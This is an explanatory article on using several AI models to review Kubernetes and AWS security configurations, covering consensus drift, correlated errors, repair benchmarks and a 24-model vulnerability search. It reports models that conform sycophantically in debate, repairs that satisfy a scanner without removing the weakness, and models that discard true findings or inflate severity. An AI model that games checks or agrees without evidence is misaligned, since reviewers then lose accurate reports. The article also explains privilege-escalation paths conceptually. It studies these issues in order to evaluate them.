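# Using several AI models to find weaknesses in a security configuration, and the risk of agreement without challenge

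## Security configurations, AI reviewers and misleading agreement

A security configuration is the group of settings that control who or what can reach a computer system and what they can do there. It includes permissions, network rules, the options a program runs with, and the policy for passwords and keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *configuration settings* more broadly in its glossary, as the changeable parameters of hardware, software or firmware that affect a system's security or functionality. NIST defines a *misconfiguration* as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. A program with no bugs can still give strangers access if someone chooses the wrong option.

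Organisations usually check their settings against published benchmarks, which NIST's *common secure configuration* entry defines, and automated scanners apply similar fixed rules. Engineers can now also ask a language model to find weaknesses in the configuration files, or ask several models in the hope that one catches what another misses. However, several models can agree on a wrong verdict, and engineers can mistake that agreement for confirmation.

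Most research on AI reviewers concerns source code, but reviewing a configuration is different. The effect of one setting often depends on another, which may be in a different file or be a default that no file mentions. For example, Google Cloud has two parallel systems for granting access to stored files, and a user needs permission from only one of them, so a strict policy for the whole store doesn't protect a file whose own access list makes it public. Code has interactions too, but a code reviewer can usually look up the function that a line calls, while understanding a cloud setting depends partly on the provider's documentation.

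The declared configuration may also differ from the running one, a problem known as configuration drift. Many teams describe their servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a tool such as Terraform builds what the files describe. Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026), in *RIVA*, list ways that drift occurs: a bug leaves a virtual machine without its network protections, an automatic update alters a value, or an engineer changes something by hand in an emergency. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) adds another cause, drawn from interviews at a major cloud provider. Engineers tune performance by hand because clicking a button is quicker than deploying code, and then never copy the final value back to the files. Some of these changes matter a great deal for security. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, sorts drift into four tiers of severity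 and puts changes to network rules, access policies and public-access settings in the top one.

A model that reads only the configuration files sees how the system was meant to be set up, which may differ from how it is running. Access to the running system helps, but it can also introduce errors. Abuzakuk and colleagues asked a single agent, built on the 2025 open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, to locate faults in a test cloud, and it found 22.2% of them. When they made the log-reading tool silently return nothing, the figure fell to 11.1%. Their own system, which had to check each property with two different tools before reaching a conclusion, scored 20.0% with the same broken tool. These were operational faults rather than security weaknesses, and stronger models now exist, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models would review a security configuration. But a model doing such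 a review could also mistake an empty reply from a broken tool for a fact about the system.

### A web service with five settings

Take a small web service that runs in Amazon's cloud, AWS. It uses Kubernetes, software that runs programs in containers across a group of machines (the group is a cluster, each machine a node). Five of its settings deserve a reviewer's attention:

1. The web program's container runs as privileged.
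2. The service account under which the container runs has full rights over the cluster.
3. Any signed-in AWS customer can read the storage bucket.
4. An admin port is open to the internet but requires a client certificate.
5. The deployment role may attach any role to a new function.

A container normally isolates a program from the machine it runs on. The privileged option removes most of that isolation, so an intruder who takes over the web program can go on to take over the machine. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* forbid the option even in the looser of their two restrictive profiles. They say the restriction matters less when a sandbox isolates the container from the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, but this service has no sandbox.

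The program uses its service account to identify itself to the cluster. Red Hat's *5 Kubernetes RBAC Mistakes You Must Avoid* describes the cluster administrator's role as effectively unlimited access, which service accounts typically do not need. By default, Kubernetes places the account's token inside the container, where an intruder can find it. The account's permissions interact with the privileged option. If the team removes that option but leaves the account unchanged, the intruder can use the account to start a new privileged container and reach a node that way. A policy against privileged containers may not prevent this, because Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that a user who can edit the labels on a namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) may be able to loosen the policy there.

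The storage bucket's access list grants read access to the Authenticated Users group. AWS's *Access control list (ACL) overview* defines this group as any authenticated AWS user in the world, though the name sounds like it means the company's own staff. The team gave the group read access to both the bucket and its files, so outsiders can list the files and open them. AWS disables these access lists by default, which would have made the grant ineffective, but the team enabled them and left no other block in place, so the weakness is real.

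The admin port is guarded, though it looks worse than the others. The caller's machine must present a client certificate, which is a cryptographic credential. On AWS, a load balancer stands between the internet and the service and can handle the certificate in two modes. AWS's *Mutual authentication with TLS in Application Load Balancer* explains that in verify mode the load balancer checks the certificate and blocks requests from unauthenticated users, whereas in passthrough mode it forwards the certificate unchecked and leaves the check to the program behind it. The service uses verify mode and trusts only certificates that the team issued. An attacker can still try to enter through the port, but will be blocked without one of these certificates. The port therefore belongs to the attack surface, which NIST's *attack surface* entry defines as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker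 can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data.

By contrast, the deployment role looks harmless. A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or service can take on, and a function is a small program that AWS runs on demand. The deployment role can create functions, run them and attach roles to them, which is roughly what deployment requires. AWS explains the danger using the example of Alice, a user who isn't allowed to access any stored files. If Alice can pass a role with storage permissions to a service, the service can access the files for her. Similarly, an attacker who gains control of the deployment role can create a function, attach an administrator's role to it and run it.

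According to AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles*, this works only if no other policy forbids the transfer, both roles belong to the same account, and the powerful role trusts the service that runs functions. One powerful role in this account does trust that service. A scanner may well catch the combination without any AI, since Datadog's *Role with privilege escalation by actions 'lambda:CreateFunction' and 'iam:PassRole' and 'lambda:InvokeFunction'* is a ready-made rule for it. According to the rule's description, an attacker can gain any role in the account, but this is overstated because the role must trust the service. Still, the rule is a fair baseline for AI reviewers, which deserve little credit for finding what a fixed rule already finds.

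The service thus has four real weaknesses and one setting that only resembles a weakness. A finding is one claimed weakness, with its location, the reason it matters and the conditions under which an attacker could use it. A false positive is a finding that describes a weakness that does not exist or that nobody can use. Recall is the share of real weaknesses that a review finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. Suppose a model reports the container, the service account, the bucket and the admin port. It has found three of the four real weaknesses, so its recall is 75%. Three of its four findings are real, so its precision is also 75%. A model that reports only the container has a precision of 100% but a recall of 25%.

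### Four ways to organise the review

The simplest arrangement is to pool independent reviews, in which each model sees the configuration but not the other reviewers' findings or verdicts. Somebody then merges their lists. The reviewers may be copies of one model. In a cross-model review, the reviewer is a different model from the one that produced or first reviewed the material. Pooling can never lower recall, because the merged list contains everything on the separate lists, but it also includes their false positives.

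A vote starts from the same separate reviews and keeps only what a majority reports. Suppose each of three models independently has a 30% chance of noticing the deployment role. At least one model notices it with probability 1 − 0.7³, about 66%, so pooling will probably catch it. At least two notice it with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, about 22%, so a vote will probably miss it. Likewise, if each model has a 30% chance of wrongly reporting the admin port, the false positive survives pooling 66% of the time and a vote 22% of the time. These figures all depend on the models being independent. If the three models always make the mistake together, the false positive has a 30% chance of appearing under either method, because a vote can't filter out a mistake that all three share.

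In a debate, models read each other's arguments over one or more rounds before a verdict. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested two common forms. In one, the debaters are equals and a majority vote typically decides the verdict; in the other, a separate model acts as judge. Unlike a vote on separate reviews, a debate allows the one model that noticed the deployment role to explain the chain of permissions to the two that missed it, but those two can also persuade it to drop the finding.

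In the remaining arrangement, some models act as attackers and search for weaknesses, while another acts as defender and must argue that each finding is wrong or that the setting is adequately guarded. The defender's role may rotate between models with each finding or round. A good defender would clear the admin port by pointing to verify mode. But the defender must also contest true findings, and it can always find a plausible argument. For example, it could say that AWS disables access lists by default, which is true but is not a valid defence of this bucket.

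Teams can start a debate between reviewers unintentionally by letting each one see the previous one's notes. They can also misread agreement between separate reviews. *Adversarial Review* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, notes that the tool's reviewer agents work separately by default before a coordinating agent merges their findings, and warns that agents which happen to agree on a wrong finding reinforce each other. Reviewers who don't communicate can't do this directly, so the reinforcement happens after the findings are merged, when whoever reads the combined list mistakes a coincidence for independent confirmation.

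### Consensus drift and the causes of unanimity

Consensus drift occurs when reviewers move toward one verdict because others hold it, without new evidence. The term has no settled technical definition, and the literature uses "drift" for different things. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses "coordination drift" for a breakdown of consensus, which is nearly the opposite. *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues) uses "problem drift" for debates that move away from the question.

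Researchers who measure this effect use other names for it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) calls it sycophantic conformity. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports a related symptom, "reasoning collapse", in which models show no identifiable reasoning steps after a debate. Yao and colleagues define a disagreement collapse rate. Among debates in which the models disagree at the start and at least one has the correct answer, it is the share that don't end with every model correct. They tested Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, open-weight models that have since been overtaken, on general-knowledge and commonsense questions. Their rate is broader than consensus drift because it also counts debates between equals that end with the models still disagreeing. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) uses a measure closer to consensus drift. It counts how often discussion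 turns a correct majority wrong without any new evidence, and compares this with how often discussion corrects a wrong majority.

Suppose three models all report the admin port as a critical weakness. They may agree because the finding is true, because they shared an error from the start, or because they influenced one another. Shared errors, called correlated errors, can arise when models have overlapping training; for example, all three may have learned to treat an admin port open to the internet as a critical weakness. Influence can mean that one model raised the alarm and the others followed. The Gradient Institute's catalogue of risks in multi-agent systems calls the shared-error problem "monoculture collapse" and the influence problem "conformity bias". The two can also combine. *One Axis No Brake* reports that when most models start out wrong, debate amplifies the shared mistake into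 a confident consensus, and that in its multiple-choice experiments neither more models nor more varied ones fixed this. Adding information before the models revised their answers did help.

A shared verdict does not show why the models agreed. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs* argues that, on questions with several defensible answers, consensus may come from reasoning, systematic bias or chance. Thomson Reuters describes a product that treats convergence among three models as a sign of confidence, but the same article cites a 2026 paper, *Consensus is Not Verification*, which found that model errors are highly correlated within and across model families. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, by contrast, advises treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or novel case as a possible red flag.

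A team can check for some of the causes of agreement. If it records each model's verdict before any discussion and the verdicts already match, it can rule out the models' influence on one another. If they match only afterwards, the team can compare the result with a control in which the same models reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) used this control with general questions on which models at first disagreed. After twelve rounds, 94–99% of the groups that debated were unanimous, against about 36% of those whose models reflected separately. Neither step separates a true finding from a shared error. That takes evidence from outside the models, ideally from a test on the system or a copy of it to see whether an attacker could use the claimed weakness. For the admin port, the team can check in a minute whether the load balancer refuses a connection without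 a certificate.

Such a review raises three questions: what extra models find that one model would have missed, whether a defender offers real challenge or merely produces objections on demand, and how reliable the final audit is when its findings are checked against the running system. Few experiments have tested these questions directly on configurations. Most of the evidence comes from source code and general question answering, where a reviewer rarely has to ask whether the text under review matches what is actually running.

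## What language models find in Kubernetes configurations

Teams tell Kubernetes what to run by writing manifests, which are text files in YAML format. Each manifest declares one or more objects. A Deployment sets which containers run and with what options, a Role grants permissions, and a NetworkPolicy limits which programs can reach each other. Kubernetes then tries to make the cluster match the files.

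A rule-based scanner reads a manifest as a tree of fields and runs a fixed list of tests on it. One test reports any container whose security settings include `privileged: true`, and another reports containers that have no memory limit. The tests are fast and give the same answer every time, but they cover only what somebody has written a rule for. The scanner has no information about the team's intentions, so it reports a port the team opened on purpose as well as one left open by mistake. It can check a combination of settings only if a rule describes that combination, as Datadog's does for the deployment role in the example service. If it reads only files, it misses configuration drift.

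Scanners also contain different rules. In *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, Ghorab and Saied (2026) ran three scanners on 2,097 files from the official collection of Helm charts, which are reusable templates for Kubernetes applications. Kube-score reported 1,082 misconfigurations, Snyk 1,058 and Datree 611. After the researchers removed duplicates by hand, 1,686 remained, so no scanner contributed more than 64% of the combined list. These figures are approximate because the breakdown by object contains some errors (for Pods, the combined total is lower than Snyk's alone). Many of the findings, such as a missing health check, concern reliability rather than security. Still, combining the results clearly helped, and these tools are much simpler than language models.

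### Models trained on scanner output

Ghorab and Saied then used the same three scanners to label training data for language models. They collected manifests from GitHub, kept those that passed Kubernetes' own syntax check, and labelled a manifest misconfigured if at least one scanner flagged it and safe otherwise. They fine-tuned four models on these labels, all far behind current ones: BERT, CodeBERT and RoBERTa, which are small text models from 2018 to 2020, and Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024.

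The scores depended heavily on how much text the model saw at once. On 13,723 whole files, Llama 3 had 98.6% precision but only 50.8% recall. On a set of individually labelled lines, precision and recall were both around 94%. On 276,520 single objects, such as one Deployment or one Role extracted from its file, both were above 99.8%.

Both the low score and the high one are less informative than they look. On whole files, all four models had a recall within about a point of 50%. If the researchers averaged recall over the two classes, a model that gave every file the same verdict would also score 50%, so the models may have learned very little from whole files. The set of single objects was unusually easy. It had too few misconfigured objects, so the researchers made more by deleting protective fields, inserting risky ones such as `privileged: true`, or changing safe values. They kept an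 altered object only if a scanner flagged it, so a model can do very well on this set by learning the scanners' rules.

The more basic problem is that the scanners supplied the correct answers. If all three scanners miss a real weakness, the label is "safe", and a model that reports the weakness is scored as giving a false positive. If a scanner flags a harmless setting, the model has to flag it too to get full marks. Recall and precision here measure agreement with the scanners, and a model with perfect scores would make the same errors they do, which is an extreme case of correlated errors. A team that ran the scanners and then asked this model for a second opinion would get agreement almost automatically.

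The results of the study's final comparison are hard to interpret without independent labels. The researchers ran their best model on the Helm charts, which were held out of its training data, and it reported 3,209 misconfigurations, while the three scanners together reported 1,686. The researchers attribute the model's large number to its ability to recognise complex patterns that fixed rules overlook, but nobody checked the extra findings, so they could be discoveries or false positives. Under the study's own labelling rule, a finding is correct only if at least one of the scanners also made it. If both totals count misconfigurations in the same way, the model's precision on the charts was therefore at most about 53%, compared with over 99% on the single objects. *Compared to What?* (2026) similarly notes that, without human-written files scanned in the same way, a high scanner count for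 files written by language models may only mean that the rules flag almost everything.

In the error analysis, Llama 3 did well on health checks and resource limits, which follow regular patterns. It missed more misconfigurations in Roles and other access rights, where the problem was often a subtle permission or scope. It also made more mistakes on NetworkPolicies, which can be valid as written but unsafe in a particular cluster. Reviewers most need help with access rights and NetworkPolicies.

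### A test with human labels

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) used human reviewers to establish the correct answers. Two reviewers independently examined 430 scripts from GitHub and brought in a professor when they could not agree. They found security smells, patterns that suggest poor security practice, in 341 scripts and none in the other 89. The scripts were for Ansible and Puppet, which set up servers from text files, so the study's results apply only partly to Kubernetes.

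Firouzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now several generations old. When they asked only for an analysis "from a security perspective", GPT-4o found 42% of the smells and Gemini 51%. They then used a longer prompt, asking the models to identify the tool, list the smells typical of it, and check the code and comments for them. With this prompt, GPT-4o found about 90% of the smells and Gemini about 67%.

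Around nine in ten of GPT-4o's additional detections were smells visible in the text, either passwords and keys written into the script or suspicious comments, such as a note to fix something later. The longer prompt had specifically told GPT-4o to check comments.

With the longer prompt, neither model did well at identifying scripts that grant administrator rights by default. The Ansible scripts contained five such cases. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o reported 15 and Gemini 18, and that each was right about only one. The sample is tiny, but two models could easily agree on a finding like this and both be wrong. Precision on the other smells was mostly high, but it was inflated because four in five scripts contained a smell. A team reviewing mostly sound files would see a larger share of false positives.

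### Repairing a known weakness

Much of the other research uses models to repair configurations. Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, began with 2,662 posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and sorted the problems into five categories and 21 subcategories. The largest category was access and privileges, with 23.8% of posts. The others were resource management and health checks, encryption and permission management, image and network security, and filesystem configuration.

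They also compared early and stable versions of 73 Helm projects. Of 336 misconfigurations in the early versions, the developers had fixed only 72 by the stable release, and 21 new ones had appeared. The developers fixed 55% of the problems with resources and health checks but only 16% of those with access and privileges. The researchers take this to mean that developers give security a lower priority. The developers may also have considered some of the unfixed settings and judged them harmless, which a scanner can't distinguish from neglect.

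In the repair experiment, the researchers gave six models 13,495 misconfigurations and added context at each stage. A repair counted as correct if the file matched Kubernetes' official schema, which defines the fields an object may contain, and the three scanners no longer reported anything.

| What the model received | Correct repairs, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| The file alone | 7.7% to 44.4% |
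| The file and the type of misconfiguration | 81.4% to 89.9% |
| The same, with a description of the problem | 82.2% to 90.6% |
| The same, with automatic schema repair before and after | 94.0% to 98.6% |

The first row is the closest to a review, because the model had to find what was wrong on its own. Many of the failures in that row had nothing to do with security. Between 30% and 61% of the outputs were files that a program could not parse, and this fell to 5% or less once the models were told the type of misconfiguration. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the test and about one generation behind the current ones, had the best score at every stage.

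The schema repair in the last row comes from Kubecurity, a rule-based program that fills in missing fields, corrects data types and removes invalid sections. The study's abstract reports 98.50% accuracy for this hybrid, which was DeepSeek R1's score; GPT-5.4 reached 98.60%. These figures measure how often a model can clear a scanner's warnings when the problems have already been identified, not whether the application still works afterwards. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot guarantee safe behaviour in a running cluster.

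Repairs also introduced new misconfigurations. When the models were given only the type of problem, each created 224 to 519 new ones, and GPT-5.4 created the most. With Kubecurity, the range fell to 21 to 127. The study also concludes that adding a description reduced the number, but this is doubtful because the counts with a description look like a copying error. They are identical to the counts with the file alone for five of the six models, and differ by one for GPT-5.4.

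A scanner can also help during a repair by reporting that the model's first attempt failed. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick the same 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files from the test suite of the scanner Checkov. With a general instruction to fix the security problem, the models repaired 44% to 50% of the Terraform files. With up to three attempts and the scanner's feedback after each failure, Opus repaired 92%, Maverick 70% and Sonnet 68%. The Kubernetes files were easier, and both Claude models repaired all 20 on the first attempt.

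One failed repair would be easy for a human reviewer to miss. The file described a server with an unencrypted disk. Sonnet removed the server's public internet address, which looks like a sensible security improvement but left the disk unencrypted. The scanner caught the error, and Sonnet fixed the disk on its second attempt.

A repair could also satisfy the scanner without removing the weakness, because a scanner tests the text of a setting and not its effect. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) reports that this happened in 8 to 10 of 14 real-world Terraform cases for each of three older models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This rate is hard to trust, so the study doesn't establish how common the problem is. Nine of Gemini's ten cases involve one Checkov rule, which the study describes as a test for overly broad permissions. But the rule with the corresponding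 number in Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* concerns the logging of network traffic. And when the researchers supplied dependencies missing from the files, so that they could examine 31 of Gemini's repairs, they found no such cases.

Researchers have also applied language models to other kinds of configuration. *CloudFix* (2025) uses them to repair cloud access policies. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) uses one to turn plain-language requests into firewall rules, which is a different task from noticing that an existing rule is too loose.

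### Adding evidence from the running system

*KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that gives the model information about what the system actually does, which none of the tests so far did. The tool collects three kinds of log: requests to Kubernetes itself, network traffic between programs, and events inside the containers, such as a program writing a file. It condenses the logs because the raw versions are far too long for a model to read. The model then analyses and compares the logs and the manifest, recommends changes, and writes a stricter manifest for an engineer to review.

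For example, if a Role allows a program to list, create and delete Pods, but the logs show that it only lists them, the model should remove the other two permissions. GPT-4o did this with a precision of 100% and a recall of 91%, so it removed nothing that the program had used but left some unnecessary permissions in place. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had a precision of 97.5% and a recall of 76%. It did far worse at tightening NetworkPolicies, with a recall of 38.5%.

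Sgan Cohen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what mattered. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.93 to 0.83 for Deployments without the log of Kubernetes requests. For NetworkPolicies, it fell from 0.96 to 0.65 without the step that compares the logs with the manifest. The model therefore needed both the additional evidence and a separate instruction to check the files against it.

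These results come from two demonstration applications with artificial traffic, and the researchers had deliberately added many of the excess permissions. They also derived the correct answers from the logs, so the scores measure how well a model turns logs into permissions, not whether the logs are a good guide to the permissions a system needs. The request log took almost two days to stabilise under steady artificial traffic, and a real system may have a recovery job that runs once a year. If that job didn't run while the tool was collecting logs, its permissions would look unnecessary. A permission that an intruder was already using during that time would look necessary.

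Behaviour can also change how urgently a team should review a policy. For *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments*, Elsharkawy (2026) built 207 pairs of AWS events. Both events in a pair involved the same permissions and environment, but one was surrounded by ordinary activity and the other by suspicious activity. A statistical model given only the policy necessarily scored both events the same, while one also given the activity log ranked the suspicious event higher in 200 pairs. These were not language models, and the success rate is partly built in because the target scores came from a formula that itself took account of behaviour. But any reviewer given only the policy, including a language model, would also be unable to distinguish the two events.

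Unused permissions are common in real systems. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions of serverless applications, which run as small functions on demand, with what their code needed. It found that 18.8% of the applications had unnecessary permissions that could let an attacker gain further rights. A reviewer can spot some of these without logs by reading the code alongside the policy.

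### The five settings of the example service

Nobody has tested a model on the example service, but these results suggest what each of its settings would demand of a reviewer.

| Setting | What a fixed rule does | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged container | Reports it | Very little |
| Service account with full rights | Reports the grant, if it checks access rights | Context: which rights the program uses |
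| Bucket readable by any AWS customer | Reports the grant, if it scans the AWS files | Context: whether access lists are enabled and nothing else blocks access |
| Admin port | Reports an open port, which is a false positive | Context: how the load balancer handles certificates |
| Deployment role | Reports it only with a rule for this combination | Reasoning across settings: which powerful roles trust the service that runs functions |

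The privileged container is the easiest weakness to find, and a language model adds almost nothing there. The service account is harder to find than its row suggests, because its danger also depends on the container, and Kubernetes stores the account's rights and the container's options in separate objects. Ghorab and Saied got their best scores by giving the model one object at a time, but a model used that way can't detect that fixing the container leaves the intruder a second way in.

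A model trained on scanner labels would probably repeat the scanner's false positive about the admin port. A general model could do better if it also had the load balancer's settings. The bucket and the deployment role are AWS resources, so a review that covers only the Kubernetes manifests would miss both, however many models it used.

### Several models and one configuration

Several of these studies gave different models the same files, but none combined the models' findings or let the models discuss a configuration, so they don't directly test multi-model review. Some of their results still allow a rough estimate of what combining the findings might have achieved.

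Chauhan reports that, with the scanner's feedback, all three models repaired the same 30 of the 50 Terraform files, exactly two repaired another 9, and Opus alone repaired 7. No model repaired the remaining 4. Sonnet and Maverick never succeeded where Opus failed, so a team that tried all three and kept any successful repair would have fixed 46 files, the same number as Opus alone, at a higher cost. If the team had accepted only the files that at least two models could repair, it would have had 39. Finding weaknesses may be different from repairing them, though, since a weak model can by chance find something that a strong one misses.

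The figures from Firouzi and colleagues are more encouraging for pooling, because the models evidently had different strengths. With the short prompt, GPT-4o found 11 of the 16 empty passwords in the Ansible scripts and Gemini found 4, but Gemini found all 5 cases of default administrator rights and GPT-4o found 2. Of all 341 smells, GPT-4o found 145 and Gemini 177. Pooling their results would have found between 177 and 322, depending on the overlap, which the study does not report.

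GPT-4o alone found about 306 with the longer prompt, close to the maximum possible from pooling the two short-prompt reviews. Sgan Cohen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked three models to write NetworkPolicies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with a simple prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4o when the researchers split the task into a chain of prompts. Researchers comparing one model with several therefore need to give the single model an equally good prompt, or they may credit the extra models with an improvement that better instructions would have produced.

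## Twenty-four model setups searching one codebase

A good test of pooling would let many models search the same material separately and then check every finding. The closest published example, which concerns source code, is *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026). In it, Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 setups twice each on about 150 files of a production program. A setup is a model plus its runner, the software that gives the model tools and tasks. The program, which they call Conduit to protect its users, passes requests from applications to several AI providers. Its source code was public, but its flaws had not been disclosed when the scans ran, so the models could not recall published reports of them. The models ranged from small open-weight ones, such as Gemma-4-31B, to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which are recent but no longer the newest.

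### From a suspicious file to a confirmed flaw

Every setup went through the same six steps:

1. DeepSec, an open-source scanner from the company Vercel, matches text patterns against the code and selects the files most likely to contain a flaw.
2. The model investigates a batch of these files and reports flaws, each with a severity and an explanation.
3. The same model re-checks each of its findings in a new session. The prompt tells it to trace the input through the program and construct a concrete attack, or else name the protection that prevents one.
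4. The researchers, with help from models, map the surviving reports to root causes. They split any report that bundles several flaws and compare files, lines and descriptions to find duplicates.
5. A model from a different family reviews the source code behind each new root cause.
6. A proof of concept, a small program that triggers the flaw, must succeed against an isolated copy of the code.

One flaw that several models found lets a caller change the address where Conduit sends a request. Conduit checks the address in some places, but an outdated route skips the check, so an attacker can have the request and the provider's credentials sent to their own server. One model might describe this as a missing check on the route and another as a leak of credentials. If the fourth step had counted these as two flaws, the pooled total would have been too high and the models would have looked more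 complementary than they were. Galea Curmi and Wilde call matching different descriptions of the same flaw the hardest part of scaling up the study.

### What the 48 runs found

The runs found 265 confirmed security root causes and 511 ordinary bugs that an attacker could not exploit. The best setup, GLM-5.3, found 160 of the 265 (60.4%) in its two runs. Thirty-eight of the 265 (14.3%) appeared in only one setup's results, and a majority vote would have discarded all of them. The table shows eleven of the setups. The two-run totals count a flaw once if both runs found it.

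| Setup | Flaws per run | Flaws in two runs | False-report rate | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 160 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 130 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96.0 | 130 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 120 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 129 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 111 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 105 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
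| MiniMax-M3 | 69.5 | 93 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50.0 | 64 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 46.5 | 63 | 12.8% | $2.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 | 23 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

The false-report rate is the share of a setup's findings that survived its own re-check but that the later steps rejected or could not settle. Price was a poor guide to quality. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $23 and found 130 flaws, while two of Claude Opus 5 cost about $205 and found 105. But these costs cover only the search and the model's re-check. Each added setup also sends more reports to the mapping, review and proof steps, whose costs the study does not report.

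Pooling also collected false positives. Across all the study's experiments, the combined list contained 1,091 distinct claims. Of these, 243 were false and 7 remained uncertain, together 23% of the list, though the count includes some claims that the models had rejected. A team that pooled this many searches without the last two steps would have a long list to check by hand.

The 60.4% is a share of the 265 known flaws, a list that came from the models themselves. It leaves out any flaw that all 48 runs missed, so every setup's true recall is probably lower than measured. The list is certainly incomplete, because other parts of the study confirmed 65 more flaws and bugs that none of these runs had reported. The researchers classed 91 of the flaws as critical or high severity, but feedback from maintainers suggests that such labels are typically too high, partly because the models could not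 see protections outside the source code, such as network rules or a login system in front of the program. Those protections are part of the configuration, which this study did not review.

### True findings that the models discarded

For twelve of the models, Galea Curmi and Wilde also examined the findings that the third step had removed. The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 reports. Later review judged 680 of these true, 541 false and 11 uncertain, so more than half of the rejections were wrong.

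The damage was smaller than this suggests, because many of the rejected reports duplicated a flaw that the model had kept elsewhere in the same run. After the researchers removed duplicates within each run, the runs had kept 3,979 confirmed flaws and bugs and lost 455, about 10% of what they had correctly found. (A flaw that turned up in several runs counts several times in these totals.)

The models differed greatly in how many true findings they discarded when filtering their own results. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of its true findings and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 kept 77%. Their false-report rates were almost the same, at 5.9% and 5.5%, so a reader could not tell from the table alone that DeepSeek had discarded nearly a quarter of its true findings. A team that pools reviews can avoid some of this loss by collecting the findings before each model filters its own, but it then has more false positives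 to remove by other means.

### Another model or another run

Adding a model to a review also adds a run, and a second run finds new flaws even when the model stays the same. GLM-5.3 found an average of 121 flaws per run and 160 across both runs. Across the 24 setups, a single run found on average 68% to 91% of the flaws that the setup's two runs found together. The share of flaws that appeared in both runs ranged from 35% to 83%, and for GLM-5.3 it was 82 out of 160, or 51%. Not all of this variation is chance, since three of the setups changed slightly between runs. Two older Claude Opus models used a different reasoning setting, and Qwen 3.8 used a different method of calling tools.

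The other 23 setups together added 105 flaws to the 160 that GLM-5.3 had found, but this took 46 runs. Galea Curmi and Wilde did not run any setup more than twice, and they do not report the combined findings of particular pairs of models. Their results therefore can't show whether adding a second model is more useful than running the first one again.

The 38 flaws that only one setup found may reflect chance rather than special abilities in some models. Suppose every setup has a 2% chance of noticing an obscure flaw in any one run. Over 48 runs, the probability that the flaw turns up exactly once is 48 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁷, or about 37%, and it would then look like a flaw that only one model could find. On average, removing one setup from the pool would have lost only 38/24, or about 1.6, flaws.

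*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) directly compared rerunning the same model with using other models. The researchers scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with gpt-5-mini, a small and now dated model. Fixed rules selected the same 8,115 places in the code each time, and the model judged whether each was vulnerable. Single runs reported 125 to 147 findings. The ten runs together reported 243 different findings, of which only 56 appeared in every run.

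The researchers then gave the same 8,115 places to other models. One run of gpt-5-mini found 72% to 78% of what GPT-5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 each found, and about 79% of what another run of gpt-5-mini found. By this measure, switching to a stronger model changed the list only slightly more than running gpt-5-mini again. Ten runs of gpt-5-mini covered 97% to 99% of what each stronger model reported.

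This is good evidence that some of the apparent benefit of using different models comes from searching more often. However, nobody checked whether the Pillow findings were real, and the models had an unusually narrow task because the rules had already selected the places to examine. The Pillow version contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public, but only five were in those places. The ten runs found four of the five, and a typical run found one. More runs or more models could not have found the other 16.

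A second experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that changing the search method can matter more than changing the model. They used an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, with 64 vulnerabilities that its developers later fixed. Their own system found 33 with gpt-5-mini, and a second run with a different model, Kimi-K2.5, added two. Three other scanners, each with its own model and search method, added eight more. Each system ran once, so chance explains part of both gains. All five missed the remaining 21, four of which were in files that none of the systems could parse. Configuration errors were outside the system's scope, but a configuration review can also miss errors if its tools never pass some files to a model.

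*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for repeating runs and keeping only the findings that recur. The researchers, who work for the security company Snyk, ran five setups of older Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. Of the 158 model findings that matched one from Snyk's own scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that did not match appeared only once.

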